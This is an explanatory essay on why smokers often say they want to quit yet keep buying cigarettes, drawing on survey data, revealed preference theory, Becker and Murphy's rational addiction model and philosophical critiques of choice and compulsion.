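# Addiction, temptation and what a person really wants

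## The gap between what smokers say and what they do

A preference-behaviour gap is a lasting mismatch between what a person says or judges they want and what they repeatedly choose. The standard examples come from addiction and temptation. A woman who smokes a pack a day tells her doctor that she wants to quit, buys another pack on the way home, and by bedtime wishes she hadn't. A man plans at breakfast to eat salad for lunch, but chooses cake at the counter. He isn't addicted and has much less at stake, but like her he repeatedly acts against his own plan, making the same one every Monday and breaking it most days.

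Philosophers have puzzled over such people since Plato. Economists encountered them because they usually infer what people want from what they buy, and addiction researchers meet them as patients. The three groups disagree about which evidence settles what the smoker wants: the purchase, her considered judgement, her wish to be rid of the craving, or the choice she would make if she were calm and well informed. Governments that restrict cigarettes need an answer to decide whether to count smokers' lost pleasure against the policy, as do programmers whose software learns people's preferences from their behaviour and must interpret repeated cigarette purchases.

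### How common the gap is

In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed the 2022 round of a yearly US household survey. An estimated 28.8 million adults smoked, and 67.7% of them wanted to quit. Over the previous year, 53.3% had tried and 8.8% had succeeded, meaning they had stopped within the year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. The National Cancer Institute, which tracks successful quitting from the same survey, calculates the success rate as a share of current smokers and recent quitters combined, including people who never tried to quit. Among those who tried, roughly one in six succeeded. The rates had changed little by 2024, when 25 million American adults still smoked. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* gives 55% for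 attempts and about 11% for success that year.

The wish to quit varies much less by education than success does. VanFrank and colleagues found that among smokers aged 25 and over without a high school diploma, 64.3% wanted to quit and 4.0% had succeeded, compared with 67.8% and 16.8% among those with a graduate degree. Smokers aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 45 to 64 to want to quit (56.5% against 69.9%, with a wide margin of error for the younger group) but far more likely to have tried (74.4% against 47.5%). The share of a group that wants to quit is apparently a poor guide to the share that will try. For some smokers, there is no gap between what they say and what they do. *Predictors of cigarette discontinuation and reduction among adults never planning to quit* reports that 17% of American adults who smoke do so every day and plan never to stop.

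The share of smokers who say they want to quit also depends on how the question is asked. *State-Specific Cessation Behaviors Among Adult Cigarette Smokers* (Wang, Walton and colleagues, 2019) used a survey in which smokers rated their interest in quitting from 1 to 10, and counted any answer of 2 or higher as interest. By this very low standard, the share interested in quitting ranged from 68.9% in Kentucky to 85.7% in Connecticut. The British charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) used a higher standard. In the 2025 poll behind its *Over a Million Quit Smoking in 2025* (2026), 53% of smokers wanted to stop, but only 22% chose the answer that they "REALLY want to stop".

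The share of smokers who say they intend to quit falls further when the question includes a deadline. In 2024, 56.2% of British smokers intended to quit and 24.4% intended to do so within three months, according to the UK Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025). For 2025, ASH's *Smoking statistics* gives 52% and 20% from the same survey, plus 16% who did not intend to stop, which leaves about a third who gave neither answer. In South Korea in 2020, 66.4% of smokers planned to quit and 6.5% planned to do so within the month, according to *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*. So the familiar two thirds are people with some wish to stop at some time, assuming they tell interviewers the truth.

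Regret at having started is at least as common. In *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (2017), Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,331 American smokers in 2014 to the question "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" They found that 71.5% said no, about 21% did not know, and about 8% would do it again. Earlier surveys found more regret, including the telephone interviews with over 8,000 smokers in Canada, the United States, the UK and Australia used in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004). Nayak and colleagues quote earlier figures ranging from 79% in Malaysia to 92% in Thailand and Canada. They think the difference may be partly due to method, since the older surveys used a five-point scale and some interviewed by telephone. Young smokers answer similarly. In ASH's *Most Young Smokers Wish They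 Had Never Started* (2026), 69% of British smokers aged 11 to 17 would not have started if they could go back, though the sample included only 163 of them.

Smokers who regret starting often do not try to quit. In the 2014 American sample, 71.5% regretted starting and 61.8% had not tried to quit in the past year, so at least a third of the whole sample regretted starting but had made no attempt to quit in that time.

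### Six terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, all things considered. If the smoker prefers never smoking again to continuing, she ranks it higher after counting everything that matters to her, including the pleasure of smoking. Her *stated preference* is the ranking she gives when someone asks, in this case the doctor. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking an observer infers from what she chose when she could have chosen something else. She bought a pack when she could have kept her money, so the observer infers that she ranks the pack above the money. The purchase doesn't show how she ranks a course of treatment, because the shop didn't sell one.

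A *craving* is a felt pull towards a cigarette. It comes and goes over the day, and she can have a strong one while preferring to go without. Her *better judgement* is her conclusion about which option is best, all things considered. It will usually match what she told the doctor, but she could have told him what he hoped to hear and privately concluded that smoking suits her. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can judge quitting best and still prefer to smoke, so it helps to keep judgement and preference separate. *Welfare* is how well her life goes for her. Quitting might make her life go better even if she would rather smoke, while a woman of ninety with few other pleasures left might be better off with her cigarettes even if she would rather quit.

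### This cigarette, quitting and having quit

A smoker who says "I want to quit" may mean that she wants to go through quitting, or only that she wants to have quit. A cigarette now would give her ten minutes of relief. Quitting would involve some weeks of withdrawal, bad temper and turning down cigarettes, after which she might enjoy having quit for thirty years. She can much prefer having quit to continuing to smoke and still, without contradicting herself, choose not to go through those weeks.

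Suppose having quit is worth B to a smoker, an attempt imposes a burden of C on her whether or not it works, and it works with probability p. An attempt is then worth making only if pB is greater than C. If p is one in six, about the average in the CDC's figures, having quit must be worth more than six times the burden of an attempt. Her own chance may be better or worse, and treatment could raise it. But a smoker who sincerely longs to be an ex-smoker and does not try this year may have consistent preferences and think an attempt would probably fail.

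A smoker may also seem to want each cigarette but not the habit. One more cigarette adds almost nothing to her risk and gives real relief, so she might prefer one more to one fewer however many she has already smoked this year. If she prefers n + 1 cigarettes a year to n for every n from 0 to 7,299, and her preferences form a ranking, then she prefers 7,300 a year, a pack a day, to none. So if she truly prefers none to 7,300, either there is some number at which she would rather stop or her preferences do not form a ranking. An observer cannot tell which is true from what she buys tonight.

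The survey questions also ask about different things. The regret question is about never having started, which is no longer an option for anyone who smokes. A woman can wish she had never started and still prefer smoking to quitting now that she is dependent on cigarettes.

### Ignorance, changes of mind and missing alternatives

Other situations can look like the gap from outside, with words pointing one way and purchases the other, and they call for different help.

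A smoker who doesn't know what cigarettes do to her can say she wants a long life and buy a pack without any conflict, and the remedy is to tell her the facts. Much of the regret about starting to smoke fits this pattern. Most of the smokers Nayak and colleagues studied had started without much thought, more than half had not considered how long they would continue, and those who started thoughtlessly were more likely to regret it. (The researchers acknowledge that memories of a first cigarette decades ago are unreliable.) Ignorance is a weaker explanation for why smokers still buy cigarettes today. Of the smokers with regrets, 48.3% thought a lot about how smoking could harm their health, compared with 14.9% of those without. Such smokers know roughly what cigarettes can do to them, though they may still underestimate their own risk, as earlier research suggests many do.

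Someone who wanted to quit in January, reconsidered in March and now smokes contentedly has changed her mind, so her smoking no longer conflicts with what she wants. The gap exists only if the wish to quit persists, or keeps coming back, while the person smokes. A one-off survey cannot establish that for any individual, though questions about quit attempts help. The British survey behind ASH's figures for 2025 counts only occasions on which respondents decided to try to make sure they never smoked again. Of people who had smoked in the past year, 35% reported at least one such attempt, and 29% of those were still not smoking when interviewed. A relapse after such a decision could be a change of mind, but it is hard to explain a fifth relapse that way when a sixth attempt follows.

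Some smokers want to stop but lack the means. VanFrank and colleagues found that only 38.3% of Americans who tried to quit used counselling or medication, and among the uninsured only 20.4% did. Menthol smokers were more likely than other smokers to want to quit (72.2% against 65.4%) and to try, yet they succeeded at about the same rate. VanFrank and colleagues suspect this is partly because menthol smokers use treatment less. If a smoker can't get treatment, buying a pack doesn't show whether she would rather have the cigarettes or the treatment. But lack of means cannot be the full explanation. Among smokers with a graduate degree, the most successful educational group, 64.9% had tried to quit and 16.8% had succeeded, so roughly three in four of those who tried had failed.

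### Four readings of the gap

Suppose instead that the smoker knows the risks, has not changed her mind and could get treatment if she asked for it. Her brother does her shopping and would like to buy what she wants. On Sunday she asks him never to buy her cigarettes again, but on Tuesday evening she messages him to ask for a pack.

A man deciding whether to bring a smoker a pack of cigarettes may think her actions show what she wants. She has bought cigarettes with her own money nearly every day for years, and it takes little effort to say she wants to quit. If he thinks this, he brings the pack and doesn't take "I want to quit" seriously until she stops buying. But her purchases are evidence of a preference only if she was really able to go without, so he must check whether she was.

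Or he may take her at her word. She has told him, the doctor and her friends the same thing for years, and on this reading she fails to do what she wants each time she buys cigarettes. He leaves the pack on the shelf and perhaps buys nicotine gum. But Tuesday's message is also her word, so he needs a reason to trust Sunday's statement over it. He might reason that she was calm on Sunday, or that she will stand by what she said then for longer, and it matters a good deal which reason he gives.

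Perhaps both messages accurately reported what she wanted. On Sunday she preferred to go without, and by Tuesday, after a bad day and six hours without nicotine, she preferred the cigarette. If her brother sees it this way, his problem is rather like dividing something between two people. He has to decide whether her instructions from Sunday may bind her on Tuesday, and knowing that her preferences shift does not settle that. If he decides to follow them, he had better arrange things early, because by Tuesday evening she will object.

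There may also be no answer for him to find. Her words, purchases, cravings and regrets are all real, and people ordinarily use "wants" for them all because they usually agree. When they conflict, she may have no single overall preference, just as a man whose feet differ by two sizes has no single shoe size. The brother then cannot settle the matter by deferring to her preference. He has to go by something else, such as her welfare, the promise he made on Sunday or her right to run her own life, and admit that the choice is partly his.

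He doesn't have to read every case the same way. He could fetch lunch for the man at the counter, bring the cake because the man plainly wants it, and still refuse to conclude from a pack of cigarettes that his sister wants to smoke.

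## Revealed preference and the case that smokers want to smoke

The man who brings the smoker her pack because she has bought one nearly every day for years reasons much as economists do. Their method goes back to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction nobody could measure, and Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that needed only prices and purchases. In his theory, a shopper's purchase reveals that she prefers what she bought to every other basket of goods she could have bought for the same money or less.

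For purchases to add up to a ranking they must not contradict each other, so Samuelson imposed a consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded B, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A. Say a pack of cigarettes and a cinema ticket cost $10 each, and one week she spends $70 on seven packs. Three packs and four tickets would also have cost $70, so she reveals a preference for the seven packs. The next week packs go up to $12, tickets fall to $8, and she buys three packs and four tickets for $68. That is consistent, because seven packs would now cost $84. Had she switched at the old prices, she would have broken the condition. (Ruling out circles through three or more baskets takes a stronger condition, which Hendrik Houthakker supplied in 1950.)

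A woman who buys a pack of cigarettes every day at a steady price easily meets the consistency condition, whatever she tells her doctor, because the condition compares purchases only with other purchases. A smoker who keeps trying to quit buys a pack on Monday, none on Thursday and another on Sunday, all at the same price. Her preferences therefore look less consistent than those of someone who has never tried to quit.

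Applied to smoking, the argument runs like this:

1. She could have gone without the cigarettes.
2. She knew what her options were.
3. When a person freely chooses among options she knows, her choice expresses her ranking of them.
4. So she prefers smoking to not smoking, whatever she tells her doctor.

Many addiction researchers doubt that a dependent smoker is free to abstain, but suppose for now that she is.

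### Is the wish to quit only talk?

Anyone who concludes that smokers want to smoke has to explain why two thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. Kristian Niemietz of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues in the institute's *Talk is cheap* that they say so because it is respectable. Saying you want to quit, he writes, makes you "at least a repentant sinner". He was answering Zack Cooper, a health economist who had argued on television that paying people to quit is not patronising, since surveys show that most smokers want to. Niemietz compares these smokers with people who tell pollsters they would never set foot in a big supermarket, which then opens and does well.

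In household spending surveys, the purchases people report for most goods add up to roughly what the national accounts record. Tobacco is a big exception. British households report less than half of recorded cigarette purchases, and American households less than 40%. In Econlib's *Smoking, Social Desirability Bias, and Dark Matter*, the economist Bryan Caplan repeats these figures without adding data of his own. He attributes the underreporting to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

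Embarrassment may explain only some of the missing cigarettes, since whoever fills in the household's spending diary may not know what a husband or a teenage son spends on tobacco, and heavy smokers may be less willing to take part. But even if embarrassment explains all of them, it doesn't follow that smokers lie about wanting to stop. A woman who is ashamed of smoking and longs to quit has at least as much reason to leave cigarettes out of her diary as a contented smoker who fears disapproval. Under-reporting is evidence against the sincerity of the wish only if people who fake the wish under-report more than people who mean it, and neither Niemietz nor Caplan offers evidence that they do.

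Health surveys also ask about quitting only if someone admits to smoking. The smokers most anxious to look respectable can deny that they smoke, which leaves them out of the two-thirds figure.

Some of the evidence that smokers want to quit goes beyond what they say. About half of American smokers report having tried to quit in the past year. That is still self-reported, but if they did try, they went through some bad days. In the discussion under *Talk is cheap*, a commenter who appears to be Niemietz himself says he gave up smoking by handing a friend a banknote to keep if the friend ever saw him smoke. Someone who only wants to look repentant has no need to risk money. By the economist's own standard, that choice reveals a preference for not smoking, and anyone who judges by behaviour alone has to weigh it against all the packs he had bought.

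Niemietz is probably right that some smokers say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and many more may have only a mild desire to quit, as the British poll that included "REALLY want to stop" among its answers suggests. But he concludes that people's preferences cannot count among the arguments for paying them to quit. An unreliable survey isn't enough to show that, because it leaves open whether smokers prefer to smoke or to quit.

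### What a choice shows about a ranking

The premise that a free choice expresses a ranking could be a definition or a claim about psychology. Beck (2024) argues against a recent revival of revealed preference theory in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, and describes the theory's core as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. On that view, the woman who keeps buying cigarettes prefers them by definition. She can agree and still say that she meant something else when she told her doctor she wanted to quit. If a preference is instead a state of mind that helps to produce the choice, the premise is a substantive claim about her psychology and can be false.

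The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that what people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he recommends that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders turned the reasonable demand that economics be testable into an unreasonable ban on mentioning states of mind.

A smoker might buy a pack every Friday, each time believing it will be her last because she plans to quit on Monday. She chooses "one more pack, then quit" over "quit tonight". After twenty years she has bought about a thousand packs without ever choosing to smoke for life. Smokers do make this kind of mistake. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) cites a survey in which 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31%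 had quit by then. So the premise that she knew her options requires her to know both the health risks and what she will do next month.

An economist can reply that choices also reveal beliefs. If an observer offers the smoker a small prize for correctly predicting whether she will be smoking at Christmas, her bet reveals what she expects, provided that the prize is too small to change her smoking. The method is sensible, but the observer has to assume that she wants the prize. Assuming some of her preferences makes it possible to learn her beliefs, which can then be used to infer her other preferences. Without such assumptions, her choices fit almost any ranking of her options, given strange enough beliefs, for example that cigarettes cure coughs.

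Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, criticized the theory on different grounds. In a 1993 paper he imagined a man visiting a distant acquaintance. The man stays if he is offered tea, but leaves if he is offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks Samuelson's condition, because he chose tea over leaving in the first case and left in the second, when he could still have had tea. Yet he behaved sensibly, since he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

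Sen also stressed that people choose out of manners and duty. For example, a woman who has nearly given up smoking might accept a cigarette from a grieving friend because refusing would feel like a rebuke. If her preference is her ranking with everything considered, including kindness, then she did prefer to accept. But an observer who concludes that she prefers smoking has mistaken kindness for a wish to smoke, and will wrongly predict that she smokes at home.

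The usual reply is to describe the options more finely. "Tea with a host who keeps cocaine" is a different option from "tea", so the visitor never contradicted himself. That is reasonable in his case, but an observer who may redescribe options at will can make any purchases consistent, for example by treating a cigarette on Monday, a cigarette on Thursday and a cigarette after a quarrel as three different options. To limit the redescriptions, the observer must know which differences matter to the smoker, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. Sen complained in 1973 that the revealed-preference approach left too little room for learning about other people by talking to them.

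A smoker's purchases can still be good evidence of what she wants, if we have a believable account of what she expects to happen and which options she thinks she is choosing between. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, two economists at the University of Chicago, supplied a very complete one.

### Becker and Murphy's rational smoker

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes a smoker who has stable preferences, foresees what each cigarette will do to her, and follows the plan that gives her the most utility over her life. Becker and Murphy set out to show that such a person could still get hooked, smoke more and more, feel miserable, and quit overnight.

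Her utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much she smokes now, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock, the accumulated effect of her past smoking. The stock grows with each cigarette and fades by itself:

change in S = c − δS

where δ is the share that fades in each period. If she smokes a steady 20 a day and a tenth of the stock fades daily, S levels off at 200, since the 20 new units then replace the 20 that fade. If she stops, half of it is gone within a week. (Becker and Murphy also let her spend money to run the stock down faster.)

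For a harmful good like cigarettes, a larger stock makes her worse off whether or not she smokes, but it can also make the next cigarette worth more to her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with a small stock her evening is worth 10 without a cigarette and 11 with one. With a large stock, it is worth 3 without and 7 with. The larger stock makes her evening worse either way, but it raises her gain from smoking from 1 to 4.

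A smoker in Becker and Murphy's model also considers the full price of a cigarette, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later. Suppose a pack does damage she would initially pay $6 a year to avoid, the damage fades at 25% a year, and she discounts the future at 5% a year. Over a long life, the future harm comes to 6/(0.05 + 0.25), or $20, so a $10 pack has a full price of $30. If she discounts the future at 35% instead, the harm comes to $10 and the full price falls to $20. She smokes up to the point where one more pack is worth its full price to her.

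Smoking more today then pulls her in two directions tomorrow. Her larger stock makes a cigarette more valuable, but it also raises the full price, because each further unit of damage hurts more than the last. Becker and Murphy use the term *adjacent complementarity* for the case in which the pull towards smoking wins. Write m for the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of another cigarette, k for how steeply the harm mounts as the stock grows, and σ for her discount rate. Near a steady level of smoking, the condition is

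(σ + 2δ)m > k

With m at 1.5, k at 1 and δ at 0.25, the left side of the condition is 0.825 for a woman who discounts at 5%, so the condition fails. For a woman with the same tastes who discounts at 35%, the left side is 1.275 and the condition holds. Becker and Murphy call this second woman potentially addicted, meaning that if she consumes more now, she will consume more later. Their definition doesn't require harm or struggle, and they apply it to jogging, religion and television as well as to heroin.

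When the complementarity is strong, some levels of smoking become tipping points, or unstable steady states. Suppose a smoker's tipping point is five cigarettes a day. At exactly five, new smoking replaces the part of her stock of past smoking that fades, so she could stay there indefinitely. If she smokes slightly more, the stock and her appetite grow until she levels off at perhaps 20 a day. If she smokes slightly less, she drifts down to none. This would explain why relatively few people smoke just a little for years. It also means that a temporary spell of trouble can push someone past the tipping point and leave her smoking after the trouble has ended. Becker and Murphy's examples are peer pressure in the teens and the stress of fighting in Vietnam.

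When complementarity is stronger still, a cigarette this evening is worth a lot to the smoker if she will be smoking tomorrow, and much less if she won't. Her best plan is therefore either to smoke heavily from now on or to stop, and a small event, such as a modest price rise, can switch her from one to the other. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only when people quit abruptly, or "cold turkey". The smoker who quits accepts a large loss in the short run for a larger gain afterwards, and they see no need to assume that her will is weak.

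"A Theory of Rational Addiction" explains binge eating with two stocks that build up as a person eats. One is an appetite for more eating, which fades quickly. The other is body weight, which fades slowly and makes further eating less attractive. At first appetite grows faster and the person eats more. Then his weight catches up and he diets, until he is thin enough for the cycle to start again. This is a clever account of people who alternately gain and lose weight over months. It doesn't fit a man who plans at breakfast to have a salad for lunch and then eats cake, because someone who planned consistently would have planned to eat the cake.

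### The unhappy smoker and the one who "wants to quit"

Critics of an earlier version of the theory complained that it portrayed addicts as happy, when real addicts are often wretched. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because a death or a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy if they were prevented from consuming the addictive goods". In the invented numbers, an evening worth 7 is poor, but it would be worth only 3 without the cigarette.

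That is a good reason not to take her cigarette away tonight, but a weaker reason to let her keep smoking for the next thirty years. If she stopped for good, her stock would fade and her evenings would eventually be worth 10. By assumption, Becker and Murphy's smoker has already weighed this and decided that the later gain doesn't justify the discomfort of quitting. If a real smoker has misjudged that discomfort, she might be better off if someone prevented her from smoking, however unpleasant the first month.

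Becker and Murphy see no difference between smokers who say they want to stop but can't, single people who say they want to marry but can't, and disorganised people who want to become organised. On this reading, such people mean that they will change when they find a way of doing it whose long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. This is also consistent with failed attempts, because a smoker who doesn't know which method will suit her may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before something works.

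This reading is more generous than Niemietz's because it accepts that the smoker means what she says. It fits someone who would love to be an ex-smoker but isn't trying to quit this year much better than it fits a woman who buys a pack on the way home and wishes by bedtime that she hadn't. A single man who wants to marry does not usually turn down a chance to do so every evening and regret it the same night. If the woman correctly judged when she bought the cigarettes that they were worth the money and the later harm, and has learned nothing since, she has no reason to regret buying them.

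Another difficulty is regret at ever having started, which seven in ten American smokers in the 2014 survey felt. A person who foresees everything can have bad luck, but she can't find herself more addicted than she expected. In 1995 the economists Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos revised the theory to allow for such regret. In their version, people differ in how easily they get hooked, and nobody knows which type she is until she has experimented. Most who experiment come to no harm, but some find out too late and wish they had never begun. This plausibly explains regret about the first cigarette, but it does little to explain regret about smoking another one tonight, since a woman who has smoked for twenty years already knows her type.

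### What cigarette prices show

Becker and Murphy had evidence that smokers look ahead. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking damages health. They cite an estimate that by 1975 the report had reduced consumption per head by 34%. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third, even though the worst of the harm to them was decades away. Becker and Murphy think this refutes the view that most smokers were too short-sighted to care. They concede that the people who kept smoking, whose wishes are the ones in dispute, may have been more short-sighted than those who quit.

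Prices allow a sharper test. If smoking now and smoking later reinforce each other, a smoker who expects a price rise next year has a reason to cut down this year, so as not to arrive there with a large stock and an expensive appetite. Someone who smokes purely out of habit will cut down only once the price has gone up. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for the difference in cigarette sales and prices across American states from 1955 to 1985. Leaving out the refinements, they estimated an equation of this form:

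smoking this year = a × price this year + b × smoking last year + d × smoking next year

For a creature of habit b is positive and d is zero, while for a planner both are positive. Next year's smoking is partly an effect of this year's, so they used next year's price to isolate the part that this year's smoking doesn't cause. They found that sales were lower when the following year's price was higher, and that the response to a lasting price change was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run, as one would expect if the stock takes time to adjust.

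This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Gruber and Kőszegi point out that smokers could seldom have known next year's price, because legislatures passed only eight of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. The sales figures record shipments from wholesalers, so they include stockpiling as well as smoking. And if taxes were rising in the states where smoking was falling fastest, higher taxes next year would be associated with less smoking this year even if nobody looked ahead. When Gruber and Kőszegi allowed each state its own trend, they found the opposite of the original result, with higher taxes next year associated with more smoking this year.

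In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test of rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges and found them all apparently addictive. Their simulations suggest that, with aggregate data, almost any good whose consumption changes slowly is likely to appear addictive. Defenders of the theory blame the form of the equation. When they use a different equation, also derived from Becker and Murphy's model, milk drinkers show habit without foresight, while smokers still show both. The new equation resolves the problem with milk but does not make the original estimates reliable.

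Gruber and Kőszegi also devised a better test. They looked at smoking in the months between a state passing a tax rise and the rise taking effect, when people could know about a tax they weren't yet paying. They measured smoking with birth records, which covered about four million births a year and from 1989 showed, in most states, how much the mother smoked. An announced rise that would push prices up by 10% cut mothers' smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect, or 1.5% when the estimate allowed for separate trends in each state. Cigarette sales meanwhile went up. When California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around six.

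Women who have just given birth have unusual reasons to think about the future, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers think only about the present. The results don't show that smokers are carrying out plans they endorse. Gruber and Kőszegi built a rival model in which the smoker looks ahead but gives extra weight to the present, so she keeps abandoning her own plans. It implies much the same response to an announced tax, and they could not tell the two models apart with their data.

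### Elster, Skog and Rogeberg

The philosopher Jon Elster, for years the theory's main critic, called Becker's approach conceptually incoherent. He objected, among other things, to Becker's later idea that people can invest in becoming more patient. Elster argued that anyone who wants to be moved by the distant future is already moved by it, so a really impatient person would have no motive to invest. But being moved comes in degrees, and someone who gives the future a little weight may find it worth a little effort to give it more. The objection also doesn't apply to the 1988 model, which treats the discount rate as fixed. Even the economist Ole Rogeberg, whose criticism is harsher in most respects, has disputed the charge of incoherence.

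Elster is more convincing when he observes that many addicts are ambivalent and look for ways to control themselves. Becker and Murphy can explain a smoker who buys nicotine gum, because gum makes it less unpleasant to go without. They have more trouble explaining the man who gave his friend the banknote. He made smoking more expensive without making it any easier to abstain, and a person who reliably follows his best plan gains nothing by making an option worse if he wasn't going to take it.

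Ole-Jørgen Skog, a Norwegian sociologist, asked in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction* (1999) whether the habits that Becker and Murphy group together are really of one kind or only look alike, as sharks and whales do. Skog defines addiction by how hard it is to abstain, whereas Becker and Murphy define it by the effect of past consumption in raising present consumption. A keen jogger may run more the more she has run, and still stop without much trouble when she moves to a city with bad air. Becker and Murphy could answer that this effect is weak for her and strong for a heroin user, so the difficulty of stopping is a matter of degree. Their model can make stopping as costly as they like. But a person weighs a cost and then accepts or declines it, and many smokers say they decided to bear the cost of stopping and then failed to, so explaining their failure as a high cost assumes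 the very point in dispute.

In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, Rogeberg (2004) makes the most sweeping attack, arguing that the theory's assumptions are absurd once put into words. Under the theory, a person deciding whether to light a cigarette or eat a chocolate bar must estimate precisely how it will affect her future stocks, know all future prices, norms and regulations, and plan her consumption of everything from moment to moment until she dies. Rogeberg also turns a common defence of mathematical economics against the theory. Economists say they need mathematics because even very intelligent people reason badly about complicated trade-offs without it, so he asks why we should suppose that smokers solve such problems in their heads.

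The standard answer is that nobody has to solve these problems consciously. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory may treat people *as if* they were solving a problem, so long as it predicts what they do. People can learn to make good decisions through habit and practice without being able to do the sums, but it is less clear how a smoker could practise deciding whether to smoke. She starts once, usually young, and the worst harm comes decades later, when she can't go back and choose differently.

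Rogeberg also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable. By varying the assumptions, economists have derived consumption that rises, falls, cycles or moves chaotically, and quitting that is sudden or gradual, so they can reproduce almost any pattern they observe. "Unfalsifiable" seems slightly too strong, because the claim that smokers look ahead passed the announced-tax test, which it could have failed. But a failure would not necessarily have refuted the theory. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their notion of rationality is weak and permits any discount rate, however high, so they could have described smokers who ignored announced taxes as rational people who care very little about the future.

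A year later, Rogeberg partly defended such theories. In *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) suggest that a false and even bizarre theory can be a handy way to bundle facts, which economists can then use in larger explanations. The theory then supports only what follows from those facts. For example, smokers respond more to a lasting price rise than to a brief one, and a finance ministry can rely on this fact when estimating revenue from a cigarette tax.

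Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts would be unhappier without their drug needs more support than this. It is true only if smokers actually face and solve the problem the model describes, and Friedman himself warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from a theory that merely predicts well. Gruber and Kőszegi's rival model illustrates why. A smoker who is following her plan and one who is breaking hers can respond to prices in much the same way, yet taking the cigarettes away for good might wrong the first and help the second. The smoker's brother has Sunday's instruction and Tuesday's message, but he can't tell from his sister's purchases which kind of smoker she is.

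## Whether addictive use is a choice at all

The argument that smokers want to smoke starts from the premise that they could go without. If a smoker couldn't, buying cigarettes would be as involuntary as a sneeze and wouldn't show how she ranks her options. Addicts often describe their drug use as involuntary. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, quote a description of a heroin user who felt a sudden, irresistible craving and rushed out of his house to find some heroin, knowing that it was disastrous for him. Yet he presumably still took his money and headed for somewhere he could buy it.

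A *compulsion* is a desire so strong, or control so impaired, that the act does not count as a choice. A desire is irresistible if no reason or effort available to the person at the time would have overcome it. Few desires, if any, are that strong, but many more are unpleasant to resist. A smoker could refuse tonight's cigarette, but she would sleep badly and quarrel with her husband. If she smokes to avoid that, she is making a choice, much like a man who hands his wallet to a robber. He prefers losing the wallet to being shot, but that does not mean he wanted to be rid of it. Similarly, she prefers smoking to a night of withdrawal, but that does not show whether she would prefer smoking to not smoking if withdrawal were painless.

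Control can also be impaired when the desire is ordinary. To resist, a smoker who has given up has to notice what she is doing and remember why she meant not to. If she is tired, she may light a cigarette before she remembers that she has given up. Impairment comes in degrees and varies over the day, so in some cases there may be no clear answer to whether she chose to smoke.

### The gun-to-the-head test

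Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, argues that addiction is an extreme preference. Economics explains behaviour by what people are able to do and what they prefer, and Caplan uses this distinction to restate the view of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Flu and paralysis reduce what a person is able to do, but Caplan argues that alcoholics have the same options as everyone else and an unusually strong preference for drinking.

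Caplan sorts the doubtful cases by asking whether a change in incentives alone would change the behaviour. A paralysed man can't walk even with a gun to his head. If a drinker puts down his glass when someone points a gun at him, then he was able to stay sober and preferred to drink. Caplan adds that much milder incentives are usually enough, since drug users buy less when prices rise and many will abstain for a moderate payment. His *The Spread of Szaszian Economics* quotes the psychiatrist Sally Satel, who asks the reader to imagine bribing an Alzheimer's patient to keep her dementia from getting worse, which would not work.

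The test is a good one for irresistible desires, because if the threat works, the desire was not strong enough to override every reason to resist it. If the threat fails, the desire may still be resistible, as Caplan acknowledges, because a martyr who refuses to recant at gunpoint is still choosing. The test also cannot distinguish a desire that is easy to resist from one that is terribly hard to resist, because a threat of death outweighs almost any hardship. Someone with flu could drag herself to work at gunpoint too. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, a reply to the psychiatrist and blogger, Caplan grants that flu changes people's preferences as well as their abilities.

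The test also covers only a moment. A commenter on Econlib (2006) objected that most mentally ill people might act normally for a short time under threat and then collapse, as a sick person may briefly find unusual strength. Quitting requires something more like a long run of successes. Suppose a smoker who has stopped feels ten urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one. She would very probably resist the next urge without any threat, but her chance of resisting all 300 in a month is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A threat that lasted all month might improve her chances, but only by supplying the vigilance she lacks.

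Even if a smoker could have abstained, it doesn't follow that she wanted to smoke. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to London, who are often injured because they look left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. Such a visitor would look right if someone threatened to shoot him for not doing so. He was able to look right all along, but he has no preference for looking left, and he would thank anyone who pulled him back. A response to incentives shows that a person could have acted differently, but what he did may still have been a mistake or against his better judgement.

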